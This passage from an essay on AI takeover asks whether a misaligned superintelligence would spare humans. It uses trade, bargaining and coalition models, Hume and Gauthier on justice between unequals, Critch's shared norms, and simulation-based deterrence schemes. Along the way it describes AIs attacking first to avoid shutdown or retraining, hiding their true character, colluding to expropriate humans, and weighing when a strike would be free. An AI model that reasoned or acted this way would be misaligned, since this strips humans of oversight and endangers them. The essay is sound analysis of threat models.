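In a footnote, Thompson defends the premise that humans are worth keeping. He allows that the AI might be better than humans at making zinc, but making it would use computing power that could go to interstellar engineering. The AI would give up less by letting humans make the zinc. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous.

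Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the 6 hours Freedonia needs to make 10 hot dogs, it could make 22.5 buns, while Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make the same 10 hot dogs. So Sylvania should make the hot dogs. It makes 45 and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Both countries end up with what they wanted and work fewer hours than they would without trading.

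The last column shows the gain over having no trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's countries own themselves and can refuse a bad deal. If a dictator in England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would be up to him. He could take their labour, their land or both. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly argues that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some protection against it, but gives no extra security to people who have none.

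Yudkowsky himself objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. The table lists Sylvania's workers only as hours of labour and omits the food they need. People sent horses to glue factories after the tractor arrived, even though horses still had a comparative advantage in something.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with one of each has 3 acres to plough. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has two fifths of the day left and hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has three fifths of the day left and hauls 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, even though it is worse at both jobs. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer a dollar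 a day, but if it costs $1.20 a day to keep, he is better off without it.

Something like this happened to real horses. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the historian Gregory Clark, who counts 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. By 1960, the horse population in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak.

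Earlier machines had the opposite effect. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833, but trains also brought more goods to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. A machine that replaced horses at one task made them more valuable at others, until engines could replace them at nearly everything.

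Some economists answer that humans are not like horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless* lists the usual reasons: AI is an imperfect substitute for people, people can use new technology to be more productive, and people own the AIs and will spend the profits on things other people make. These are decent reasons to expect that people will still have jobs in an economy with obedient AI, but they are weaker if the AI is a misaligned superintelligence. Nobody would effectively own it, and it could presumably build a substitute for whatever people still did better.

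### Land and what grows on it

A worker who can pay for his own food may still be worth less to a rival than the land he occupies. Yudkowsky's example is the European arrival in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land they lived on.

One commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI*, a post that makes a similar argument, objected that Europeans and Native Americans traded intensively. They exchanged furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts at times accepted wampum as legal currency. The correction is fair, but the trade did not stop colonists from taking most of the land.

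Another commenter argued that the strong fail to trade with the weak mainly because they cannot coordinate. People would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood in exchange for never being bitten again, which would be far cheaper than exterminating them, but mosquitoes can't make agreements. The argument shows that a difference in power alone does not rule out trade. But it relies on extermination being expensive. If people could remove every mosquito for free and without side effects, they would have little reason to give them blood instead.

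A rival that survives because it is useful has to produce more than its own upkeep, and the surplus has to be more than the stronger party could get by using the same land and energy some other way. Suppose a group of people produces 10 and needs 3 to live on, so that the AI can take at most 7. If machines on the same land would bring the AI 9 after their own upkeep, it loses at least 2 in every period that it lets the people stay.

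*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) suggests how these tests might turn out. It models an economy in which computers can do all human work and computing power keeps growing. Wages do not fall to zero, because computing power is always scarce and a worker frees some of it for other uses. But wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. All eight billion human brains together would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of that total.

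Total wages in his model nevertheless end up higher than before AI. If they didn't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as before. Restrepo says this argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would expand the supply of both and partly because people own the land and would collect the rent. An AI that could destroy people without loss to itself would not need to pay them rent. Restrepo is writing about an economy with working markets, and even there he concludes that "we would not be missed" if people stopped working.

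The premise of Thompson's argument is probably true for a while, because an AI that has just become very capable would still need people to run power stations and chip factories until it had enough robots to do the work. But its makers could not count on that dependence for long, since an acquisitive AI would have strong reason to build the robots.

### Terms for a rival that makes nothing

Once B's output is worth nothing to A, A loses no trade by destroying B, so usefulness no longer protects B. Olson notes that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to justify guarding him. That low output gave them no reason to kill their neighbours either. Whether A strikes depends on the remaining terms, such as the value of B's land.

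Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He says it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a by-product, for instance through pollution. Humans could then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But an AI that needs nothing from humans would be hard to pay, and Thompson does not say what they would offer.

As in the bargaining model, people could still negotiate for a share worth up to what the AI would lose by destroying them. That share might be small. People use about a third of the world's land for farming. Even if all eight billion lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would need some six million square kilometres, or about 4% of all land. A superintelligence would probably lose much less by engineering a disease or ruining a few years of harvests than by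 giving up that much land permanently. So it might offer terms that kept only a small part of humanity alive, or more people in much poorer conditions.

Timing makes such a deal harder. A superintelligence spread across many solar systems could keep everyone in comfort with a negligible share of its resources, but early on, the Earth might be most of what it had, and land and energy would be most valuable to it then. It would also be growing stronger, so each year it would have less to lose by breaking its word. People might try to hold it to the deal with a device that would destroy something it valued if it attacked them. That could work, but only by ensuring that the superintelligence would lose something in any attack.

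Even a rival that is worth keeping may have a bad life. Thompson accepts that his patient AI might enslave people. He argues that it would avoid pointless cruelty, since torture lowers output, and that it would provide food, healthcare and schooling wherever these increased what it could extract in the long run. By the same reasoning, it would provide nothing for people too old or too ill to work, unless neglecting them made the others produce less. It also would not need to keep everyone who could work. If a tenth of the population could produce nearly all the zinc it wanted, the rest would use land and food and add very little.

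## The case that rules and precedent protect the weak

Many people too old or ill to work still own houses and savings. Stronger people could take these, but courts and police enforce laws against it. A rival that makes nothing A wants might survive in the same way, if A also has enough reason to keep the rules.

### Retaliation needs a survivor

Economists often explain cooperation between selfish agents with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets *R* = 3 if both cooperate and *P* = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* = 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get 1 when they could have had 3.

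Cooperation can last if the players expect to meet again and each will stop cooperating for good once the other defects. A player then faces the same kind of choice that Thompson's AI faced between skimming and taking everything. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the discount factor δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), which is 0.5 for these payoffs. A player with δ = 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting.

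The threat works only if the victim is still there to carry it out. If A destroys B, A gets whatever it can in later rounds with B gone. Call this *V*. It replaces *P*, what A gets when both defect, so the condition becomes δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *V*). If B was useful and A can't replace it, *V* might also be 1, and a patient A will hold back to keep its trade. But if B did little for A and leaves good land behind, *V* might be 4, which is more than A got by cooperating, so A does better by striking however patient it is.

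Someone else would then have to punish A. If other agents made A lose 3 in every round after the strike, *V* would fall from 4 to 1, and A would refrain if δ were at least 0.5. A loss of 1 or less per round would never be enough. This loss is the expected penalty in the sum. But the outsiders need a reason to impose it, because they will usually lose something by punishing A, and B can no longer compensate them.

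### Fear of being next

A powerful agent might spare a weak rival to protect itself. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly instead of deceiving people or trying to escape. In discussions of AI takeover, Barnett has also argued that powerful AIs would have selfish reasons to respect the property of weak humans. If many AIs competed for wealth, each would want protection against theft by the others. An AI that helped to rob humans would weaken the rules that kept its own wealth safe.

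His example is people over 80. A modern state could easily seize everything they own, but other citizens would then wonder whether their own group was next. *The case for AI property rights* argues on the same grounds that violent expropriation is unattractive even when it would be easy.

Suppose A would gain *g* by robbing humans, but doing so would raise its chance of later losing its own wealth *W* by a small amount ε. A refrains if ε*W* is greater than *g*. If A owns 10,000 times as much as humans do, an increase of slightly more than one in 10,000 is enough to deter it from taking everything they have. A greater imbalance in wealth may make humans easier to rob, but it also reduces the added risk needed to deter A.

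Barnett adds that AIs would age in a sense, as newer models surpassed them. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to be old one day, and an AI that expected to become obsolete might want a similar rule against harming less capable agents. Humans could live on capital or pensions arranged in advance. He thinks humans would be easier to accommodate than wild animals, since they could still negotiate and keep agreements after their work had lost most of its value.

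Critics reply that human rules depend on feelings AIs may lack. Most people want to do what the people they respect approve of, and they dislike cheats enough to punish them even against their own interests. This makes it fairly easy to find honest police officers and judges. If every agent obeyed only when it benefited from obeying, somebody would have to watch the enforcers, and those watchers would need watching too. Barnett answers that people adopted contract law and financial institutions by trial and error, not instinct, because they worked, and that AIs with similar problems would have similar reasons to adopt them.

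That is a reasonable answer for rules among the AIs, but it is less clear that the rules that worked for them would include any protecting humans. The wish to set a precedent can also be a reason to attack. At Melos, the Athenians worried more about the example they would set by sparing the island than about alarming other neutral states.

### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal system that would give both humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace. They are mostly concerned with misaligned AIs of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but might lose a war. Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer has strong reasons to shut it down or retrain it, and governments would help if the AI resisted. It therefore has a reason to act first.

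Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Attacking means permanently disempowering the other side, which humans could do by switching the AI off or changing its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 1,000. But a successful attack leaves no later rounds, so the players cannot sustain peace by threatening to retaliate, and both sides attack.

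A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would fail, because no court would be left to hear the case if the AI broke it and won. Threats of punishment would not deter a misaligned AI either, because it already expects to lose everything if humans get their way.

A right not to be deleted would help an AI somewhat, but it would leave humans worse off, so the AI might doubt that they would honour it. There might also be no level of protection that works. If attacking an opponent who doesn't attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to concede more than 1,000 to make obedience better for the AI than fighting. They would then keep less than 2,999, and would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000. The AI could then get 3,999 by attacking them.

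Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Corporations already have these rights. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side broke a deal of this size, the other could sue, because the courts would still be functioning.

In the model, each completed trade gives each side 3 and leaves them free to trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

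| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of δ per trade, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.99, it is worth 300. The requirement is less severe if trades are frequent. With one trade a day, a player has to value a gain a year away at about 80% of the same gain now.

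Fear of attack can also prevent trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their new game is a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other will. A player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If future trade is worth 5,001, a player needs to be about 99.9% sure that the other side will trade before trading is worthwhile. The figure falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17% if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become very large, and they think changing the law would help by showing AIs that humans meant to cooperate.

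Research on humans supports the link between trade and peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging for groups that can hurt each other, but in neither case could one group have destroyed the other without losses of its own.

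Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal to give AIs rights doesn't help much with an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could win with trivial losses and would have little need to trade. If the first AIs considered for rights were that strong, the two write, "We are dead either way." Rights can make trade safe enough to begin, but they don't give the weaker party anything to sell.

An AI might also start at roughly human strength and later become strong enough to attack without loss. The model depends on neither side knowing when the last trade will be. If both sides knew when the AI would become invincible, the AI might obey the law until then and strike afterwards. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack sooner. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make an AI's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and not buying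 weapons. They would also deny AIs the rights to copy themselves freely and to keep their activities private. These duties could slow the AI's rise, but someone would have to be able to enforce them the whole time.

### Rules that leave the weak out

Barnett assumes that AIs which allowed humans to be robbed would find it hard to stop there. His critics think they could stop quite easily. The AIs could agree to take what humans own, share it out, and go on respecting one another's property. Every AI would be better off, and an AI would have less to fear from this precedent than a citizen would from a policy of robbing people over 80, because most citizens expect to reach that age and no AI expects to become human.

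Strong parties have made agreements like this before. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers, the Ottoman Empire and the United States agreed on rules for claiming African territory. A power that took a new stretch of coast had to notify the others so they could object. No African ruler took part. The rules helped the claimants avoid fighting one another but did very little for the people who already lived there.

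Such an agreement lasts only if the winners can trust one another afterwards. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008). In a simple version of their model, a group can remove everybody else if it has more than half the total strength. The winners lose nothing by fighting, and nobody can make a binding promise. Each party wants a larger share of the resources but cares most about surviving. The result for humans depends on how strength is distributed.

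| Strength of the AIs | Strength of humans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 2 | Everyone survives |
| 5 and 4 | 0.5 | The stronger AI can remove everyone else |
| 5, 4 and 3 | 0.5 | The three AIs remove the humans and then keep each other in check |

In the top row, the AI with strength 4 needs the humans. If it helped the stronger AI destroy them, it would be left alone with an opponent it could not beat, so it refuses and the humans survive. In the bottom row, no AI needs the humans. The strongest AI cannot beat the other two together, and no two AIs can safely gang up on the third, because the stronger of the pair would then turn on its partner. All three can rob the humans without making themselves less safe.

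So the existence of many powerful AIs is not enough to protect humans. Humans are safe in this model if removing them would upset a balance that some AI depends on. Even very weak humans could matter if the contest was close, for instance if the two AIs had strengths of 5 and 4.6 and the humans had 0.5. But this would be a matter of luck, and the balance would soon change if the AIs grew at different rates.

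The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) that human cooperation evolved because groups that cooperated beat individuals who did not, and that many competing AIs might develop similar values for the same reason. Such cooperation requires agents of roughly equal power who gain from working together, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. A single dominant AI would have nobody to keep it in check.

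Millidge distinguishes an agent that is "more powerful than anybody" from one that is "more powerful than everybody". The AI with strength 5 in the top row of the table is stronger than either of the other parties but weaker than the two combined, so it has to consider how they would respond. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead, in which case nobody could enforce a rule against it. Millidge thinks diminishing returns to intelligence make a world of many AIs likely. Enforcement is possible in that world, but humans still need someone who would lose by letting the AIs divide up human property. Millidge also points out that AIs might merge instead of trading, which could turn many agents into one.

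Barnett's argument is most convincing if the AIs differ greatly in strength and change rank often. A rule against robbing anyone weaker would then protect nearly every AI at some point, and the AIs might not agree on a minimum strength for protection. If the AIs were well matched and their ranks were stable, they could set that minimum just below their own strength.

### Justice between unequals

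David Hume described this kind of exclusion long before the Berlin Conference. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

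Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks rules of property exist only for their usefulness. If everyone had unlimited food and clothing, nobody would need to own any. After a shipwreck, people would grab whatever might save them without asking whose it was. He thinks rules are also useless to a party that can take whatever it wants from someone who can't resist. He applies this argument to humans and animals, then adds that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted the Europeans to imagine that they were in the same position as humans dealing with animals, and that they abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of Native Americans.

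Hume's argument implies that A's expected penalty for destroying B is zero, and that only the intrinsic value A places on B can save B. Hume's creatures could speak and reason, and could presumably have signed a treaty, but this would not entitle them to justice if the stronger party could safely ignore the treaty.

A might keep the rules from habit even when it could safely break them. But Hume's "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is generally the best policy and still cheats whenever an exception looks safe. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an argument to convince a man who felt no reluctance to cheat in this way. Millidge sees a similar problem for AIs. He regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for agents who can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI with enough computing power could calculate when stealing would benefit it.

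The philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the knave without appealing to kindness. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares a straightforward maximizer, which does whatever is best for itself at each moment, with a constrained maximizer, which keeps fair agreements with others it expects to keep them too, even when it would gain by breaking one. He argues that a selfish agent would choose to be the constrained kind if others could see its character well enough, because they would then be willing to deal with it.

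How well they need to see can be worked out from the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other with probability *p* and cooperate. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, it is fooled and exploited with probability *q*. In all other cases, both players get 1. On average, each kind of agent gets:

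- constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward: 1 + 4*rq*

If half the population are constrained maximizers, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, they average 1.7 and straightforward maximizers average 1.4. With the same even split, constrained maximizers do better whenever *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. Millidge suggests that AIs may be able to inspect one another's internal workings, which might make this condition easier for them to meet than for people.

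This gives an agent a reason to keep its word even when nobody can punish it, which the repeated game could not do. But it doesn't give the agent a reason to make an agreement with everyone, because a constrained maximizer gains nothing by cooperating with a party that has nothing to offer. Gauthier accepts that among unequals, one party may benefit most from coercing the other, and that his theory gives that party no reason to refrain. He also accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

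Gauthier's theory could still protect humans who made an agreement with an AI while they had something to bargain with. Suppose that humans help an AI while it needs them, and it promises to leave them alone later. A straightforward maximizer would break the promise as soon as it safely could, whereas a constrained maximizer would keep it even though the humans had nothing more to give. But the humans would have to tell which kind of AI they were dealing with, and a misaligned AI might be very good at hiding that.

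### What strangers would agree on

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that civilizations that cannot contact one another could still arrive at some of the same norms by reasoning about what civilizations in general would accept. These norms would not depend on any particular bargain. He calls this acausal normalcy and considers it more important than acausal trade, in which two agents that cannot communicate bargain by predicting each other. He thinks the most likely shared norms are about respecting boundaries, such as asking before entering someone's home or, for aliens, before visiting Earth. He warns that AIs would not automatically discover or obey such norms.

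Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, makes the question more exact. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people can often coordinate without talking. Two people who have to meet in Paris, with no working phones and no agreed place, may both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. Critch applies this to moral questions. For a question *Q* and a population *G* of all plausible intelligent civilizations, he asks:

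*What would be G's most common answer to Q if its members answered separately, and if everyone knew that all of them were trying to give the most common answer?*

The only answers allowed are "good" and "bad", and they apply other things being equal, so "killing is bad" leaves room for self-defence. Critch doesn't claim that real aliens are playing this imaginary game. When he calls something Schelling-good, he means that "good" would win the game, not that the thing really is good.

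Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources from an agent capable of coordination, without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. A norm against stealing helps a civilization because its members can make plans without spending everything on guards. A civilization that openly praised stealing would have trouble keeping any complicated activity going. Players in the game would notice this difference and expect others to notice it, so they would settle on calling stealing "bad". Critch thinks they would also call it bad for one civilization to destroy another, although he leaves readers to work out the details.

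He admits that a simple argument can mislead us. Suppose that 20% of civilizations would call something bad for an obvious reason, 10% would call it good for an obvious reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to understand. We might guess "bad" and be wrong. Such a mistake seems unlikely with stealing, because the case against it is so simple, but whether to spare a harmless and useless rival is a less familiar question.

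One commenter objected that civilizations might agree to protect only insiders, calling it bad to steal from their own group but good to steal from outsiders. Critch replied that groups also belong to larger systems. Two tribes, like two neighbours, do worse when they rob each other than when they trade, so the argument against theft applies between groups too. He allowed that the players might still consider it better to steal from outsiders than from insiders.

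Critch's reply works for tribes that could trade with or harm each other. It works less well for A and B, because a larger group that includes B may gain nothing from B's presence. If A can use B's land more productively, the fastest-growing civilization may be the one that takes it. Critch considers norms that help civilizations grow more likely to win, which could favour A.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, gave a more awkward example. He often shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and gives their resources to new ones. A civilization might work like this internally, with countless agents serving one superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat. Such a civilization might think stealing was good because asking permission wasted resources, or it might never consider the question. Critch answered that his game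 only concerns what civilizations would say if they were all trying to agree. That is a fair defence of his definition, but it makes the verdict less useful for predicting how Dai's civilization would treat a weak neighbour.

Another commenter suggested that the players would call it good to exploit sentient beings who have no effective power, a verdict that fits A and B almost exactly. Critch disagreed. He thinks sentient beings would support a norm of mercy as a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves. He was less sure of this than of the verdict on stealing, and not at all sure how widely they would obey the norm.

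Insurance appeals to agents who think they might need it. If A sees a one-in-a-million chance of becoming powerless and losing 10,000 as a result, full protection is worth 0.01 to it. An agent certain of remaining supreme would not give up even that much. It could still work out which norm the other players would endorse, but Critch separates recognizing a norm from obeying it. He grew up around communities where everyone knew that sex before marriage was supposed to be "bad", but most people had premarital sex anyway.

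He still gives agents with their own goals several reasons to respect these norms. Doing so makes them easier to trust, helps them avoid permanent enemies, and makes their whole civilization look like a promising partner to others. All of these benefits come from other agents who are strong enough to matter. If A were sure that no such agents existed, it could agree that destroying B was Schelling-bad and do it anyway.

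## The case that no agent can be sure a strike is free

A could hardly be sure that nobody stronger exists. A stronger party might be hiding or very far away, or it might have created the world in which A seems to be the strongest. A's beliefs about such parties affect the penalty it expects for striking, even if it has never met one. So even an agent with no kindness might refrain because it doubts that the strike is free.

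### A world that might be a test

A's world might be a computer simulation run by someone who wants to see how A treats B. If so, A could lose everything by making a strike that looked free. Someone who wanted to protect B might try to make A suspect such a test, and could do so without having any power over A.

Rolf Nelson proposed using this idea against rogue AIs in 2007. His blog posts from that year, including *Adam Elga on deterrence*, describe two programmers, Alice and Bob, who each offer to build a friendly superintelligence. Alice would succeed, but Bob would mistakenly build a machine that cares only about its own reward signal. Nobody can tell in advance which of them is the better programmer, so they toss a coin for the job. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will run a copy of Bob's machine and show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had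 won. Her AI will give the copy its reward if it treats people decently and switch it off if it doesn't.

Bob's machine cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Nelson assigns a value of 1 to seizing the world and ignoring people, and 0.999 to seizing it but leaving people reasonable freedom. If *s* is the chance that the machine is the copy, ruthlessness is worth 1 − *s* on average and decency is worth 0.999. The machine should be decent whenever *s* is above 0.001, and people do fairly well whoever wins the toss. This machine judges an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra binary digit halves the probability. The threat therefore stops working once the explanation in which the machine is the copy is more than about ten digits longer than the one in which it is the original.

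The philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar puzzle in 2004. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Because Dr. Evil can't tell which of the two he is, Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that he should surrender. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender in that position. He also admitted that neither he nor his readers would accept such an argument about their own lives, and he thought the plan would probably fail against an AI. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considered the idea, or its makers might have programmed it to believe that its world was real. He still thought the plan might be worth trying, given what was at stake.

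Bostrom discussed the idea briefly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". A later paper, *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses the machine directly and offers a proof that the machine is probably in a simulation with several levels, which is testing its benevolence. Some current AI models already suspect that they are being tested, though by their developers rather than by distant civilizations.

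### One planet for ten

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) relies mainly on rewards instead of threats. Matolcsi imagines a civilization like ours that builds an aligned superintelligence, one with the goals its makers intended, and spreads through a large part of the universe. The civilization then simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI and watches what happens when a misaligned AI takes over.

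To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this early, before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is real, and it may not run experiments to find out. If it passes, it gets ten planets in the real universe to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it fails, it can expect at most a server to run on.

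Suppose an AI wants planets and values each one equally. By sparing humans, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. If *s* is the chance of a simulation, sparing them is better when 10*s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/11 (about 9%). A reward of 1,000 planets would lower the threshold to 1/1,001.

An AI that had made the change to its code could then conquer the rest of the universe. As it did, it would become more confident that its world was real, because simulating so much would be a strange use of anyone's resources. But by then it would have given up the ability to harm the people on Earth.

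An AI that wanted only to survive might concede much more. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared them, and give it at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. If the AI thought it had a 10% chance of being in a simulation, handing over power instead of merely sparing people would raise its overall chance of survival by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. It should therefore hand over power unless doing so in a real world would raise its risk of destruction there by more than about 5.6 percentage points.

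This is more or less acausal trade between humans who succeed in one world and an AI that wins in another. The AI spares people because it predicts that the successful humans reward AIs that do so, and the humans offer the reward because they predict that AIs will respond to it. Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. To the AI, ten planets are ten times as good as one, while many humans would gladly give up ten distant planets to save everyone on Earth in another world. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also lists "acausal compensation" and rewards from aliens among the reasons a misaligned AI might keep humans alive.

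### Reasons for the AI to refuse

Soares had argued that people with present technology could not trick a superintelligence into thinking it was in a simulation. Matolcsi agrees, but his simulators would have the resources of many galaxies and would only have to fool an AI that was barely able to take over one planet. If a computer simulation was not convincing enough, they could let life evolve on a real planet under a sky of fake stars. The AI would also have no way of knowing what computers, or even what laws of physics, existed outside its world. Matolcsi's argument seems stronger on this point.

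It is harder to say why the AI should expect simulators to reward kindness. Soares points out that they might reward anything. Suppose the AI sees a 10% chance of simulators who would give it ten planets for sparing humans, a 5% chance of simulators who would give it ten for destroying them, and an 85% chance that its world is real. Sparing humans gains it 1 planet on average. Destroying them gains it 1.35, with 0.5 from the simulators who reward ruthlessness and 0.85 from taking the real Earth. The AI therefore destroys them, even though the chance of kind simulators is above 1/11.

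Matolcsi answers that an AI wondering who would simulate the Earth just before a takeover would first think of the Earth's own descendants, and that human-friendly descendants would have at least as much reason to run such simulations as misaligned AIs. That is plausible, but he admits there may be good reasons for simulating Earth that he hasn't thought of. One commenter suggested that misaligned AIs that had already won could run simulations to keep their younger selves confident that ruthlessness was safe. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations, and that humans would offer more than the AIs, because some humans would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that valued all planets equally would not.

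The AI might also refuse on principle. An agent that gives in to threats encourages others to threaten it, so a sophisticated AI might have a policy of ignoring them. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson's later list of ways his plan could fail, includes the possibility that the AI treats the offer as coercion and ignores it or retaliates. Nelson's original plan is open to this objection because it involves switching off an AI that misbehaves. Matolcsi tries to avoid the objection by ensuring that every simulated AI is glad to have existed, including the ones that fail. Soares was not convinced, because he thought an AI that cared about its own experiences would still see a threat, and an AI that cared about the wider universe would consider only how much it was offered, not the number of simulations.

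### What the winners would pay

The successful humans would have to keep a promise that no longer benefited them. Matolcsi wants to make the promise now because he fears that, a million years after surviving, he would see no reason to give up ten planets. One commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, and later ignores the vow. Matolcsi replied that a child who promised only one hundred-millionth of his future wealth would probably keep his word.

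Soares doubted that the winners would want to give up resources, since they might get more value from one large universe than from two small ones. People who think value grows in proportion to resources would also reject the deal, because it gives up ten planets to save one. Matolcsi accepts this, but his plan doesn't require everyone to agree. A few people who still cared about the losers could use their own share of the resources.

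Whether humans could offer enough planets depends on how often they succeed. Let *a* be the share of worlds in which humans succeed, and suppose each successful civilization gives away *P* planets in total. An AI that always spares humans loses one planet in each world where it has really won. The deal is good for the AI if *aP* > 1 − *a*, so each successful civilization must give more than (1 − *a*)/*a* planets. Dividing these planets among a million simulated AIs instead of giving them all to one doesn't change this result. Matolcsi accepts that, but he would still run many simulations, because some AIs might respond only if they thought they were probably in one.

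The winners' not knowing whether an AI wants paperclips, giant gold obelisks, or something else is less of a problem than Soares feared. If one losing world in a thousand has a paperclip-making AI, and one simulated AI in a thousand also wants paperclips, each such AI faces the same odds as before.

However, an AI that avoids harming people may give up more than one planet. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay in settling the universe puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of everything reachable. Allowing for expanding aliens that might also take some of what the AI had hoped for, Matolcsi puts the loss from such a delay at no more than one part in a hundred million. If avoiding harm to people slowed an AI down by a year, the winners would have to compensate it for that loss too.

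| Share of worlds in which humans succeed | Payment needed if sparing humans costs one planet | Payment needed if it costs one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 planets | 9 parts in a hundred million of the reachable universe |
| 1 in a billion | About a billion planets | 10 times the reachable universe |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | About 4 × 10²² planets | About 400 trillion times the reachable universe |

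The last row comes from Soares. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and less likely results have less weight. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't have to think that humans succeed in 20% of the branches from today. They might think that nearly all the branches end the same way, without knowing which way. If humanity is on course to lose unless 75 chance events with even odds all go its way, it survives in 1 out of 2⁷⁵ branches, or about 3 in 10²³. Soares estimated that survivors this rare would struggle to secure a single star for the losers, even if they offered everything they had in exchange.

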